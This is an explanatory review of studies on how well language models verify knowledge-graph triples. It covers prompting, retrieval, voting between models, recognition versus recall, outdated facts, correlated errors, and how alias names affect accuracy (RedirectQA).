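Adding examples made Mistral and Qwen2.5 accept far more facts, made Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini accept far fewer, and left Gemma 2 almost unchanged. Mistral's F1 for true facts rose from 0.79 to 0.89, but it would have done about as well by accepting some of its earlier rejections at random. About 76% of the additional facts it accepted were true, compared with 75% of all the facts it had rejected before. The share of false facts it caught fell from 56% to 16%.

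Examples had the opposite effect on GPT-4o mini. Its F1 for true facts on DBpedia fell to 0.36, which lowered its pooled score to 0.40, far below the coin's 0.62. By the same reconstruction, 95% to 99% of the facts it accepted were true, the highest share for any model working from memory on this dataset. It reached that share by rejecting more than three quarters of the true facts.

Balanced accuracy gives a fairer comparison because it averages the share of true facts a model accepts and the share of false facts it rejects, so the base rate does not affect it. On DBpedia, examples raised it from 0.58 to 0.62 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.63 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.54 for Mistral and very slightly for Gemma 2. On FactBench, three of the open models improved and Llama 3.1 fell from 0.74 to 0.73. Examples helped more often than they hurt, but anyone planning to use them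 would have to test them on their own model and graph.

The structured prompt without examples is just as unpredictable. On FactBench, it cut the share of true facts that Llama 3.1 accepted from 68% to 38%, but raised Mistral's from 57% to 79%. The warning against spreading incorrect information may have made Llama 3.1 stricter, but it is unclear why Mistral became more lenient under the same warning. Layout can have an even larger effect. Segala also tried a version that lists the instructions as separate points and puts the subject, relation and object on separate lines. With this version and no examples, Mistral accepted 97% of the true facts in FactBench and about half of the false ones, while Llama 3.1 accepted 32% of the true facts and 5% of the false ones.

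### Retrieval and its cost

On FactBench, retrieval improved every model's F1 for both true and false facts, with GPT-4o mini going from 0.52 and 0.72 to 0.91 and 0.90. On DBpedia, the effect depended on the model. Compared with the direct prompt, F1 for true facts rose from 0.63 to 0.82 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.56 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini, but fell from 0.85 to 0.79 for Gemma 2 and from 0.81 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1. F1 for false facts rose by no more than 0.06 for any model.

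FactCheck's analysis of the open models' mistakes covers errors made with retrieved context, not closed-book errors. Shami and colleagues had each model explain its wrong verdicts, then grouped the explanations by similarity. One category covers cases where the supplied context lacks the relevant details, and another covers places and nationalities that are inconsistent with the context, but a closed-book check has no supplied context. The totals are also close to the number of errors that the retrieval scores imply, and far from the number under the direct prompt. On FactBench, for instance, the analysis covers 275 errors by Gemma 2. Its retrieval scores imply about 277, whereas it made 712 from memory.

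Geography and nationality are the main source of error, accounting for 1,729 of Gemma 2's 2,960 mistakes on DBpedia. This finding is therefore about how models read search results, and it cannot show that their own knowledge of geography is poor. The same probably applies to the finding that errors are rarer for widely known facts.

The totals still allow a direct comparison of errors with and without retrieval. Each cell gives the number of errors from memory with the direct prompt, then the number with retrieval.

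| Model | FactBench | YAGO | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 712 / 275 | 419 / 207 | 2,315 / 2,960 |
| Llama 3.1 | 737 / 491 | 625 / 231 | 2,815 / 3,518 |
| Mistral | 816 / 417 | 801 / 108 | 2,988 / 2,605 |
| Qwen2.5 | 982 / 349 | 1,007 / 194 | 4,470 / 2,568 |

On DBpedia, two of the four models made more errors after reading ten web pages than they had from memory. Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's wide variety of relations makes it harder to find relevant pages. The age of the data may also contribute, because the triples come from a 2015 version of DBpedia and the benchmark treats a fact as true if that version supports it. A current web page can therefore contradict a fact that the benchmark counts as true.

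Checking facts from a model's memory is much faster than checking them with retrieval. With the direct prompt, Gemma 2 checked all 9,344 DBpedia facts in 57 minutes on a desktop computer. The structured prompt took the open models 0.40 to 0.70 seconds per fact, and adding examples raised that to between 0.51 and 0.89 seconds. Retrieval is slow mainly because collecting the web pages takes about six minutes per fact, or roughly eight weeks for the whole benchmark if done one fact at a time.

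### Four models voting

If models make different mistakes, a vote among them could correct many of those mistakes. FactCheck tests this with the four open models. A fact counts as true if at least three models accept it and as false if at most one does. Another model breaks ties. Shami and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini as the tiebreaker, and also larger versions of the models that agreed with the majority most often and least often.

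Ties occurred on 16–19% of facts with the direct prompt and on 21–26% with the structured prompt. Examples lowered the rate to 14–17%, and retrieval lowered it to 6–9%.

The vote rarely beat the best single model by much. With the direct prompt on FactBench, it scored about 0.69 on true facts and 0.75 on false ones, while Gemma 2 alone scored 0.75 and 0.74. The vote with GPT-4o mini breaking ties accepted roughly 860 true facts and 140 false ones, so it worked like a stricter single checker. With retrieval, the vote's scores were identical to Gemma 2's. Voting's strongest result was on DBpedia with examples, where it scored up to 0.40 on false facts, slightly more than any single model achieved, even with retrieval.

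Voting brings only small gains partly because the models tend to be right and wrong about the same facts. With the direct prompt, all four were correct on about 4,600 facts, apparently across all three datasets combined. If each model had kept its error rates for true and false facts in each dataset but made its mistakes independently, all four would have been correct on only about 2,600. When three models make the same mistake, the vote is wrong even if the fourth model is right. Voting also gives weak and strong models equal weight, so Qwen2.5, which rejected most true facts, counts as much as Gemma 2.

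The choice of tie-breaker affects the results when ties are common, although Shami and colleagues say it hardly matters. With the structured prompt on FactBench, 21% of the votes were ties, and the F1 for true facts ranged from 0.63 with GPT-4o mini as the tie-breaker to 0.74 with a larger Gemma 2. A tie-breaker that seldom accepts facts as true turns many of the ties into rejections. The choice does hardly matter when ties are rare, as with retrieval.

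Marchesin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on FactCheck, found only limited overlap between the errors of their four models. Those models come from four different companies and range from 8 billion to 685 billion parameters, and this greater variety in size may explain some of the difference from FactCheck's results. To sort entities into groups for human checking, they averaged the models' votes, which preserves information about disagreement. On NELL, these groups explained 35% of the variation in the entities' true accuracy, compared with 24% for the best single model, but on DBpedia they explained only 6%.

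### Larger models

GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, but the closed-book tests by Marchesin and colleagues suggest that size alone did not solve the problem, at least up to early 2025. On the same 9,344 DBpedia facts, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 52% of the true facts and 18% of the false ones when given six examples in the prompt. Qwen2.5, with about a hundredth of the parameters, had accepted 48% and 22% with the direct prompt. GPT-4o, the full-size model from 2024, did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 on DBpedia and no better than Llama 3.1 8B on NELL. It was slightly ahead of the open models on FactBench, but on a different version of that dataset, in which only 28% of the facts are true.

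Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both studies, so its results give a rough idea of how much the set-up matters. With examples in the prompt both times, it accepted 56% of DBpedia's true facts in Segala's runs and 75% in those of Marchesin and colleagues, a difference of 19 percentage points. For false facts, the figures were 33% and 57%, a difference of 24 points. Within the second study, the gaps between it and DeepSeek-V3 were 23 points on true facts and 39 on false ones.

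There seem to be no comparable results for the frontier models of late 2026. These models have probably learned more of the facts in these graphs, which would let them accept more true facts without accepting more false ones. They would still have to reject very few true facts to be useful for finding errors in a graph like YAGO, where 99% of the facts are true. A checker that caught every error but wrongly rejected 5% of the true facts would produce about five false alarms for each real error.

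## Recognising a fact versus recalling it: the EPFL experiments

A model can fail to recall a fact and still judge it correctly when someone proposes it. One reason is that verifying that Paris is the capital of France only requires choosing between two words, while producing the name requires picking each piece of it from the model's whole vocabulary. One wrong piece makes the answer wrong. Similarly, people can recognise a name on a list even when they could not recall it.

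Many facts that models fail to recall seem to be in their weights. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they could not reliably answer questions about 26% to 34% of them. Questions that reverse the order of the source text were harder. A model may know that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail to name the band that played its first gig there. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models.

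*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case in three small open models from 2023 and 2024. For 9% of the questions, a classifier that read the model's internal state ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Neither result guarantees that the model will be a good true-or-false checker. A multiple-choice question always contains the right answer, so the model only has to pick the best option. When the model checks a single proposed triple, it has no other options to compare, and a bias towards answering "true" or "false" can make it wrong even if it would have ranked the options correctly.

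### Do models agree with their own answers?

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) open *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* with a September 2023 exchange in which ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that approves every answer would agree with itself perfectly, so for trivia questions they had the model write one correct and one misleading answer, shuffled the two, and asked the same model to pick the correct one. GPT-4 picked the answer it had called correct 95.3% of the time on trivia and 75.8% on average over five tasks, where guessing gives 50%. These scores measure only agreement, so a model that is wrong about an actor's real first name still passes if it picks the same wrong name again.

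In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no comparison with continuous scores. For each answer, they measured the probability that the model would produce it and the probability that the model would say "yes" to it. They converted each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If recall and judgement drew on the same knowledge in the same way, the two scores would rise and fall together. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024, gave "fruit" as its most likely completion of a sentence about what olives are, yet answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It also confirmed that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a completion. The second mismatch may be harmless, since "dog" is the more natural word. Among correct answers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.55 for questions about categories. It was only 0.19 for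 trivia, where the model's likelihood of producing an answer was a poor guide to its likelihood of confirming it.

### A score that discounts the likelier verdict

Both studies examined finished models without training them further. In *The Future of Facts* (May 2026), Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre of EPFL, a Swiss university, ran experiments to find out how training creates the gap between producing and verifying facts.

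Their verification score uses the same two rates as the formula for accepted facts: s, the share of true facts the model accepts, and c, the share of false facts it rejects. They write α for the share of proposed facts that are wrong, which is 1 minus the base rate. The score and its corrected version are

U = (1 − α)s + αc

U′ = U − max(α, 1 − α)

U is ordinary accuracy. The corrected score, U′, is U minus the accuracy of a program that always gives the more likely verdict, so it is positive only if the model is more accurate than that program. For the checker from the earlier 1,000-fact example, with s = 0.8 and c = 0.88, U′ is 0.34 when half the proposals are wrong. When only a tenth are wrong, as in that example, U′ is −0.092, even though the checker's approval still makes a fact more likely to be true.

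In their experiments, Davidson and colleagues set α to 0.5, which makes U the balanced accuracy.

### Teaching models 150 invented facts

Nobody outside the companies that train large models can count how often a given fact appeared in the training text. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts, for example that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. They made 25 facts in each of six subject areas, including politics, medicine and religion, with ten differently worded training sentences per fact.

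They then trained eight open models on these sentences: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). The training text contained only statements. After each pass through the text, they asked each model to answer questions ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to judge proposed answers. They asked each verification question twice, once whether the answer was correct and once whether it was incorrect, so that a habit of answering "True" would not be mistaken for knowledge.

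All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, verification was well above chance while recall was near zero. The gap narrowed as training continued, faster in the larger models, although the smallest Phi-4 still had a gap at the end. The training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the training sentences, could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. A developer who watched only the loss would therefore not know which facts the model could recognise but not recall.

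Next, Davidson and colleagues trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. Recall of the invented facts collapsed. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off higher in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model can therefore still verify a fact it once knew well, even when it can no longer recall it.

The false statements in this part of the study were rather easy to reject. The examples Davidson and colleagues print pair an invented drug with a real disease, such as "Hoibalbali cures malaria". A model could reject that statement from what it had learned about malaria treatments, and accept the pair it was trained on because the two strange names had appeared together. A harder test would pair the drug with another of the invented diseases. Davidson and colleagues avoided such questions because, they say, these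 have no well-defined answer.

### When a fact changes

In the last phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence for a fact so that it gave a new answer, and continued training on only the new version. When asked to produce the answer, the models then gave the new one and almost never the old one. When asked to verify an answer, they still confirmed the old one as well as the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

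Nothing in the new sentences contradicted the old ones, so the training gave the models no reason to start rejecting the old ones. For the drug example, accepting both is defensible, because a drug can cure two diseases. But news reports work in the same way. An article on a new chief executive may never state that the previous one no longer holds the post, and a model trained on years of such articles can end up confirming both names. Outdated triples are therefore especially hard for a closed-book check to catch. They were once true and plenty of text supports them, and a model may accept the old name even if it gives the right one when asked who holds the post now.

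Office-holders provide a test with real facts, because only one person holds each post at a time. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 successions from Wikidata, including those of heads of state, chief executives and head coaches, and tested four small open models from 2024 that had no chat training. In 53% to 54% of cases, the models gave the former holder a higher probability than the successor. They then looked only at cases where a model could produce the successor's name when the question included a date. Of these, 4% to 10% were clear conflicts, in which the model favoured the old name without a date and the new name with one. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of the conflicts.

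A date is easy to add, so it makes sense to include one in the prompt whenever a triple's truth depends on time. But the small share of clear conflicts suggests that adding one would correct only a minority of outdated answers in models like these. In addition, Hossain and colleagues measured which name a model preferred, not whether it would reject the old one if asked.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

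To see whether large commercial models behave in the same way, Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, then the current models from OpenAI and Google. They could not control these models' training data, so they chose real facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index (heavy coverage), scores of NBA basketball games (medium) and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery (light). The events ran from 2002 to 2024, and the web grew a great deal in that time, so coverage also differs between early and late years.

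For each event, the EPFL researchers asked the model to supply the figure, to judge the true figure and to judge an altered one. They altered the index values by up to 2%, the basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five main numbers in each lottery draw by up to 20.

The results followed the same stages as the small models' training. For the least-covered events, the models could neither produce nor verify the figure. With more coverage, verification improved first, and for the best-covered events the models could do both. The share index reached that last stage at earlier dates than basketball did, and the lottery did not fully reach it for any year.

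These datasets differ in answer length as well as coverage. An index value is one number, a basketball score is two, and a lottery draw is six, so recalling a draw exactly would be harder even if the web covered all three equally well. The trend over time within each dataset is better evidence, because the form of the answer stays the same.

Some of the verdicts may also reflect guesses about the test. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies about a 2002 lottery draw contain no memory of the draw itself. One accepted the numbers on the grounds that such exact statements often match the dataset they came from, and the other said that the numbers might have been made up to test for hallucination.

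The middle stage is the useful one for checking a knowledge graph, because there a model can catch errors in facts that it could not have supplied. It probably covers many facts about lesser-known subjects. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. It could directly recall 85% of the stored facts in the first group and 63% in the second. But these facts all came from Wikipedia, and a graph of local businesses or minor officials may contain many facts that no model has stored. The name used for an entity can also make a difference.

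### Two rival claims about one game

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the gap with a dispute over the final score of a 2013 NBA game. Suppose Alice has the right score, Bob has a wrong one, and each asks GPT 5.4 to verify their own. On games from this period, the model recalled the score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time.

| The model accepts | Calculation | Probability |
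|---|---|---|
| only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| both scores | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| neither score | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

The model backs exactly one of them in about 73% of such disputes, and in those it backs Alice 97% of the time.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the two verdicts are independent, which is doubtful. If the model remembers a game, it will probably get both verdicts right, and if it doesn't, it may accept or reject both scores. The two rates alone show only that the chance of it accepting Alice's score and rejecting Bob's is between 68% and 80%, and that the chance of the reverse is between 0% and 12%. In the worst case, the model never accepts both scores, and it accepts Bob's in 13% of the games where it accepts only one. Asking it about both scores for the same games would show how often each outcome occurs.

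The rates are also uncertain. Davidson and colleagues give margins of five to seven percentage points. If the rates rest on only the 50 games sampled for 2013, those margins are single standard errors, and 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

The 50% recall rate is more impressive than the coin flip Davidson and colleagues compare it to. A coin flip would settle the dispute between Alice and Bob correctly half the time, but a guess at an exact basketball score would almost never be right. GPT 5.4 can evidently recall many of these games, and its verdicts on the others are less certain than the average rates suggest.

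### More reasoning and smaller models

GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 can write out reasoning before they answer, and the user can set how much. Davidson and colleagues compared the low and medium settings. They also tested smaller versions of each model. Companies usually make these by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. The table gives averages over the share index, basketball and lottery questions, with the low and then the medium setting in the last two columns.

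| Model | Figures recalled (low) | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.91 | 0.54 / 0.43 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.29 / 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.35 | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.63 |

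More reasoning barely changed recall, but it made all three OpenAI models accept more statements, both true and false. This was clearest in GPT 5.4 Mini. If half the statements were true, about 61% of those it accepted would be true at either reasoning setting, so the extra reasoning did not make its acceptance more reliable. The smallest Gemini model instead accepted a smaller share of the true statements when it reasoned more.

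Reasoning can help a model remember facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning consistently improved recall of simple facts. Part of the gain came from the extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 21% to 26%. Most of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. If those facts were wrong, the final answer was more likely to be wrong too. Calderon and colleagues also found that, in models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly.

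The settings may explain much of the difference. Davidson and colleagues never switched reasoning off, so the low setting may already have provided most of the benefit of reasoning. Their questions also leave little scope for reasoning to help, because few related facts would lead a model to the closing value of an index on a particular day.

Distillation reduced both recall and verification. The smaller models rarely recalled a figure that the largest one had missed, so their knowledge was close to a subset of the larger model's. Davidson and colleagues also report that the gap between recall and verification widens as models shrink. That gap needs careful interpretation because it uses verification accuracy without subtracting the 0.5 expected from guessing. GPT 5.4 Nano had the widest gap, 0.39, even though it recalled nothing and its verification accuracy was below chance. Nano declined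 many of the recall questions but none of the verification questions.

Davidson and colleagues define affirmation bias as the share of true statements a model accepts minus the share of false ones it rejects. The bias was 0.18 for GPT 5.4 at the low setting and about the same for its smaller versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had essentially none (−0.01), but the bias was 0.14 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.22 for Flash Lite. In Google's models, then, the bias appeared along with distillation, perhaps because the small models retained more of the tendency to agree than of the facts.

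Not all language models lean this way. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini tended to reject true facts in the KGValidator and FactCheck tests. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models generally tended to answer "no" to English questions, whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leanings in both directions among newer models. A threshold or prompt tuned to correct one checker's bias could therefore make another checker worse.

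### Last week's number one

Davidson and colleagues used music charts to look for outdated facts in the large models. The Billboard Hot 100 ranks songs in the United States every week, so the correct answer for a given rank keeps changing. The researchers asked the models whether a certain song held a certain rank in a certain week. False claims named either another song from the top ten or the song that held the same rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later.

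GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both worse at rejecting the second type. In a statistical model that controlled for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of a correct rejection were roughly 40% lower for both. The effect was strongest for adjacent weeks and faded by a distance of five weeks. GPT 5.4 had more trouble with songs from earlier weeks than with songs from later ones, while Gemini 3 Flash had about equal trouble with both.

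This resembles the small models' habit of confirming old answers, but the cause may be different. The false claim names a song that did hold third place, but in the previous week. The models may remember the song and its rank but be unsure of the week, rather than having failed to replace an older fact with a newer one. The practical risk for a knowledge graph is similar either way. A checker is more likely to accept a triple about a club's manager or a company's headquarters when only the dates are wrong than when the name is unrelated.

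### When both models are wrong

Using a second model from another company should help if the two make different mistakes. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash, both at the low reasoning setting. The table shows how often both gave the same wrong verdict, followed by the rate expected if their errors were independent (the product of their separate error rates).

| Shared error | Share index | Basketball | Lottery |
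|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject a true statement | 0.4% / 0.2% | 2.4% / 1.7% | 8.2% / 6.4% |
| Both accept a false statement | 3.0% / 0.9% | 17.2% / 7.5% | 40.2% / 29.1% |

The two models jointly accepted about one in six of the altered basketball scores, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both models to approve a score before adding it to a database would still let those errors in. On the share index, where each model was over 90% accurate, shared false acceptances were rare but more than three times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

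Some of this overlap may come from hard questions rather than shared false beliefs. Suppose half of the games are old, and two models make no errors on recent games but err independently on half of the old ones. Each model is then wrong on 25% of all games. If their errors were independent across all games, both would be wrong on 6.25%, but the true rate is twice that, 12.5%, because both models' errors fall on the old games. Davidson and colleagues do not separate this effect from shared misinformation. Someone filtering facts faces shared errors in both cases, but the remedy differs. A third model might help with misinformation that only some models have absorbed, but not with games that hardly any text describes.

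Larger comparisons also find overlapping errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors, but with only 46 questions the result was not statistically significant.

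GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave different verdicts on 22% of true statements. Gemini was usually right in these cases, while GPT 5.4 was correct in about a third of them. Facts on which the models disagree therefore deserve a closer look, but always accepting Gemini's verdict would lead to many errors.

### Errors that models make themselves

A program made the false statements in the share index, basketball and lottery tests by altering true figures. The errors in a machine-written knowledge base, however, are statements to which a model assigned a high probability, so they are harder for that model to catch.

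*Mind the Gap* (2024) tested this situation with trivia questions and Qwen 2 models of several sizes. Each model answered the questions, scored its own answers and discarded the ones it scored poorly. If verification were much better than recall, the remaining answers should have been clearly more accurate. The improvement was less than one percentage point for every model, including the largest, which had 72 billion parameters and answered 41% of the questions correctly.

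Davidson and colleagues suggest that these facts were common enough in the training text for models to recall them about as well as they verify them, but this is hard to reconcile with a model that missed 59% of the answers. A simpler explanation is that the models were judging their own mistakes instead of altered figures, although the Qwen 2 models were also older and had no chat training, which may also have mattered. Davidson and colleagues also define a score for self-checking but did not test methods in which a model filters its own answers.

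A different checker, particularly a stronger one, may do better. In further tests with Llama 2 and Qwen 2 models, *Mind the Gap* found that filtering helped more with larger checkers and less with larger generators, because a stronger generator's errors are harder to spot. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models judge each other's answers to very hard exam questions, and found that newer models had improved more at judging than at answering. However, many of those questions require reasoning, so a checker can find a flaw in the argument, whereas a bare triple contains no argument and the checker must already have the fact in memory.

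## RedirectQA: the same fact under different names

A closed-book check normally uses one name for each entity, but the model may have learned the fact under a different one. For example, the French DJ David Guetta also releases music as Jack Back. A model that knows David Guetta's occupation could still misjudge a triple about Jack Back.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) measures how often changing a subject's name changes the outcome. Its dataset, RedirectQA, starts from Wikidata triples and takes other names for each subject from Wikipedia's redirects, which forward readers from one name to an article under another. For example, "NYT" redirects to "The New York Times". Every version of a question has the same relation and correct answer, so only the subject's name varies.

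Some redirects aren't alternative names, such as a book title that may lead to the article on its author. Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by kind, and Nishida and colleagues picked 33 kinds that supply another name for the same entity. They grouped these into three types.

| Type | Redirect name | Article title | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | Stevland Hardaway Judkins | Stevie Wonder | 8,667 |
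| Spelling variants | Nicolas Sarközy | Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 |
| Typical errors | Christian Ronaldo | Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 |

Some names count under more than one type. The dataset has 14,672 triples and 15,888 pairs of names, each pair being a redirect name and the article's title. The researchers dropped redirect names that were also Wikidata's English label for another entity, which makes it less likely that a model's wrong answer was about a different entity with the same name.

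The RedirectQA experiments covered 13 models, none newer than 2025. Ten come from families with public training data. These are four sizes of Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters), four of OLMo 2 (up to 32 billion) and two small sizes of OpenSciRef. The other three are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4o mini. Each prompt contained 15 worked examples about other relations, followed by a question such as "What is Jack Back's occupation?"

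### Which names cause trouble

Spelling variants changed the outcome least often, alternative names and abbreviations changed it most often, and typical errors usually fell in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often contain the familiar name. Larger models were more consistent in several model families, though not for every type of name. Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini also gave right answers under one name and wrong ones under another. A second wording of the questions produced much the same pattern.

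An earlier Japanese-language paper, *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2025), gives exact figures for Pythia-12B, a 2023 model, tested on a smaller version of the dataset.

| Type | Pairs | Right under the title | Of those, also right under the other name | Of the rest, right only under the other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 4,731 | 1,117 | 69% | 5.9% |
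| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 3,028 | 84% | 5.8% |
| Typical errors | 705 | 181 | 71% | 4.0% |
| All | 12,468 | 4,303 | 80% | 5.8% |

Pythia-12B therefore lost 31% of its correct answers when the question used an alias or abbreviation, and 16% when only the spelling changed. The second figure is surprisingly high for changes as small as a missing accent or full stop. Some of the loss probably has little to do with names, since almost any edit to a prompt can change the answer when the model has learned the fact only weakly. Neither paper reports how often the outcome changes when the question is reworded but the name stays the same.

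The 2026 paper also describes a pilot on PopQA, an existing set of questions about entities of varying popularity. With redirect names added, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. It was right only under the redirect name in 608 pairs and only under the title in 2,821. Those 2,821 pairs were 40% of the ones it got right under the title.

The corresponding share of mismatched pairs in the smaller RedirectQA is only 10.8%. One reason is that more than half of those pairs are spelling variants. Another is that Pythia-12B answered 49% of the pilot's questions correctly under the title but only 35% of RedirectQA's, so the pilot had more correct answers that could become wrong under another name. Two wrong answers count as consistent even if they differ, so a model that answered every question wrong would score as perfectly consistent.

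### Jack Back and Pepillo II

Pythia-12B gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ", but answered "actor" when asked about him under his alias, Jack Back. It also gave the right occupation for the baseball player Stan Coveleski, but answered "actor" when the question misspelled his name as "Stan Covaleski". "Actor" looks like the model's default answer for unfamiliar names.

The reverse also happens. Asked what sport José García Castro plays, the model wrongly answered "baseball". Asked about him by his nickname, Pepillo II, it correctly answered "soccer". Nishida and colleagues infer that a model doesn't always recall a fact best from the name people treat as standard. That is plausible here, because José, García and Castro are very common names, while "Pepillo II" is distinctive. But the model could also have made a lucky guess, since a Spanish nickname with a number attached sounds like a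 footballer's.

Names often lead models to guess in this way. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* that a model can name the native language of the actor Jean Marais just because his name looks French. They also asked Alpaca-7B, a small 2023 model, about Shakespeare's job. It answered "playwright" when they used his name and "boatman" when they used his nickname, the Swan of Avon. Changing a name can therefore remove a helpful clue or add a misleading one, regardless of what the model remembers.

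### How often the model has seen the name

A model might store a separate copy of a fact for each name, or one copy that it can reach from any name. To find out which is closer to the truth, Nishida and colleagues used the ten models with public training data. They used a program to link each mention of an entity in the training text to its Wikipedia article. For each question, they then counted how often the entity appears under the exact name in the question (name frequency) and how often it appears under any name (entity frequency).

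Entity frequency and name frequency were both related to accuracy in all ten models. For Pythia-12B, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.18, respectively. The two counts overlap because every appearance of a name is also an appearance of the entity. The researchers therefore computed partial correlations, which measure how one count relates to accuracy after removing what the other explains. Each cell below gives the partial correlation for entity frequency, then for name frequency.

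| Model | Questions using the title | Questions using another name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.15 / −0.01 | 0.15 / 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.18 / −0.07 | 0.13 / 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.11 / −0.03 | 0.07 / 0.11 |

A model probably shares much of what it learns about an entity across the entity's names, but recalls it less reliably from a rare name. In every model, entity frequency helps predict correct answers even after accounting for name frequency, which suggests that text about "David Guetta" helps with questions about "Jack Back". For names other than the title, name frequency usually also helps after accounting for entity frequency, which suggests that some names are better than others at prompting the shared knowledge.

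The evidence for this is fairly weak. A correlation of 0.22 means that entity frequency accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy. The analysis covered only about 14% of the name-and-fact combinations, because the program had to find both the entity and the exact name at least once. The program may also miss mentions under unusual names. The counts for those names would then be too low, and some of the effect of name frequency could be wrongly attributed to entity frequency. When the researchers kept only redirect names with more than ten mentions, the link with entity frequency remained in all ten models, but the separate link with name frequency was statistically significant only in OLMo 2.

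Experiments that follow a model through training also suggest that names matter. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had labelled the mentions of each entity, including indirect ones such as "the team". The models learned facts better when the text named the entities explicitly.

### From answers to verdicts

RedirectQA tests question answering, so it does not directly show how changing a name affects true-or-false verdicts. The effect could be smaller than in question answering, because the proposed triple already includes the answer, and "DJ" may help a model identify Jack Back. It could also be larger if the model tends to reject anything unfamiliar.

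In the earlier example of 1,000 facts, 900 of them true, the checker accepted 720 of the true facts. If the loss from aliases carried over in full, with verdicts on true facts changing at Pythia-12B's rates and verdicts on false facts staying the same, the checker would accept about 505 of the true facts. The accepted facts would still be about 98% true. But because the checker would reject more true facts, only 18% of the rejected facts would be false, compared with 33% before.

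No published experiment seems to take a set of true and false triples, change only the subject's name and compare the verdicts. The 2026 paper does include one yes-or-no test of whether Pythia-12B can tell that two names belong together, with questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" The model answered yes for only 33% of the true pairs and no for 71% of the false ones, which is barely better than guessing. However, the researchers made half of the false pairs by changing one character in a name. If that name was already a misspelling, the changed version is still a misspelling, so the pair is labelled false when it is true.

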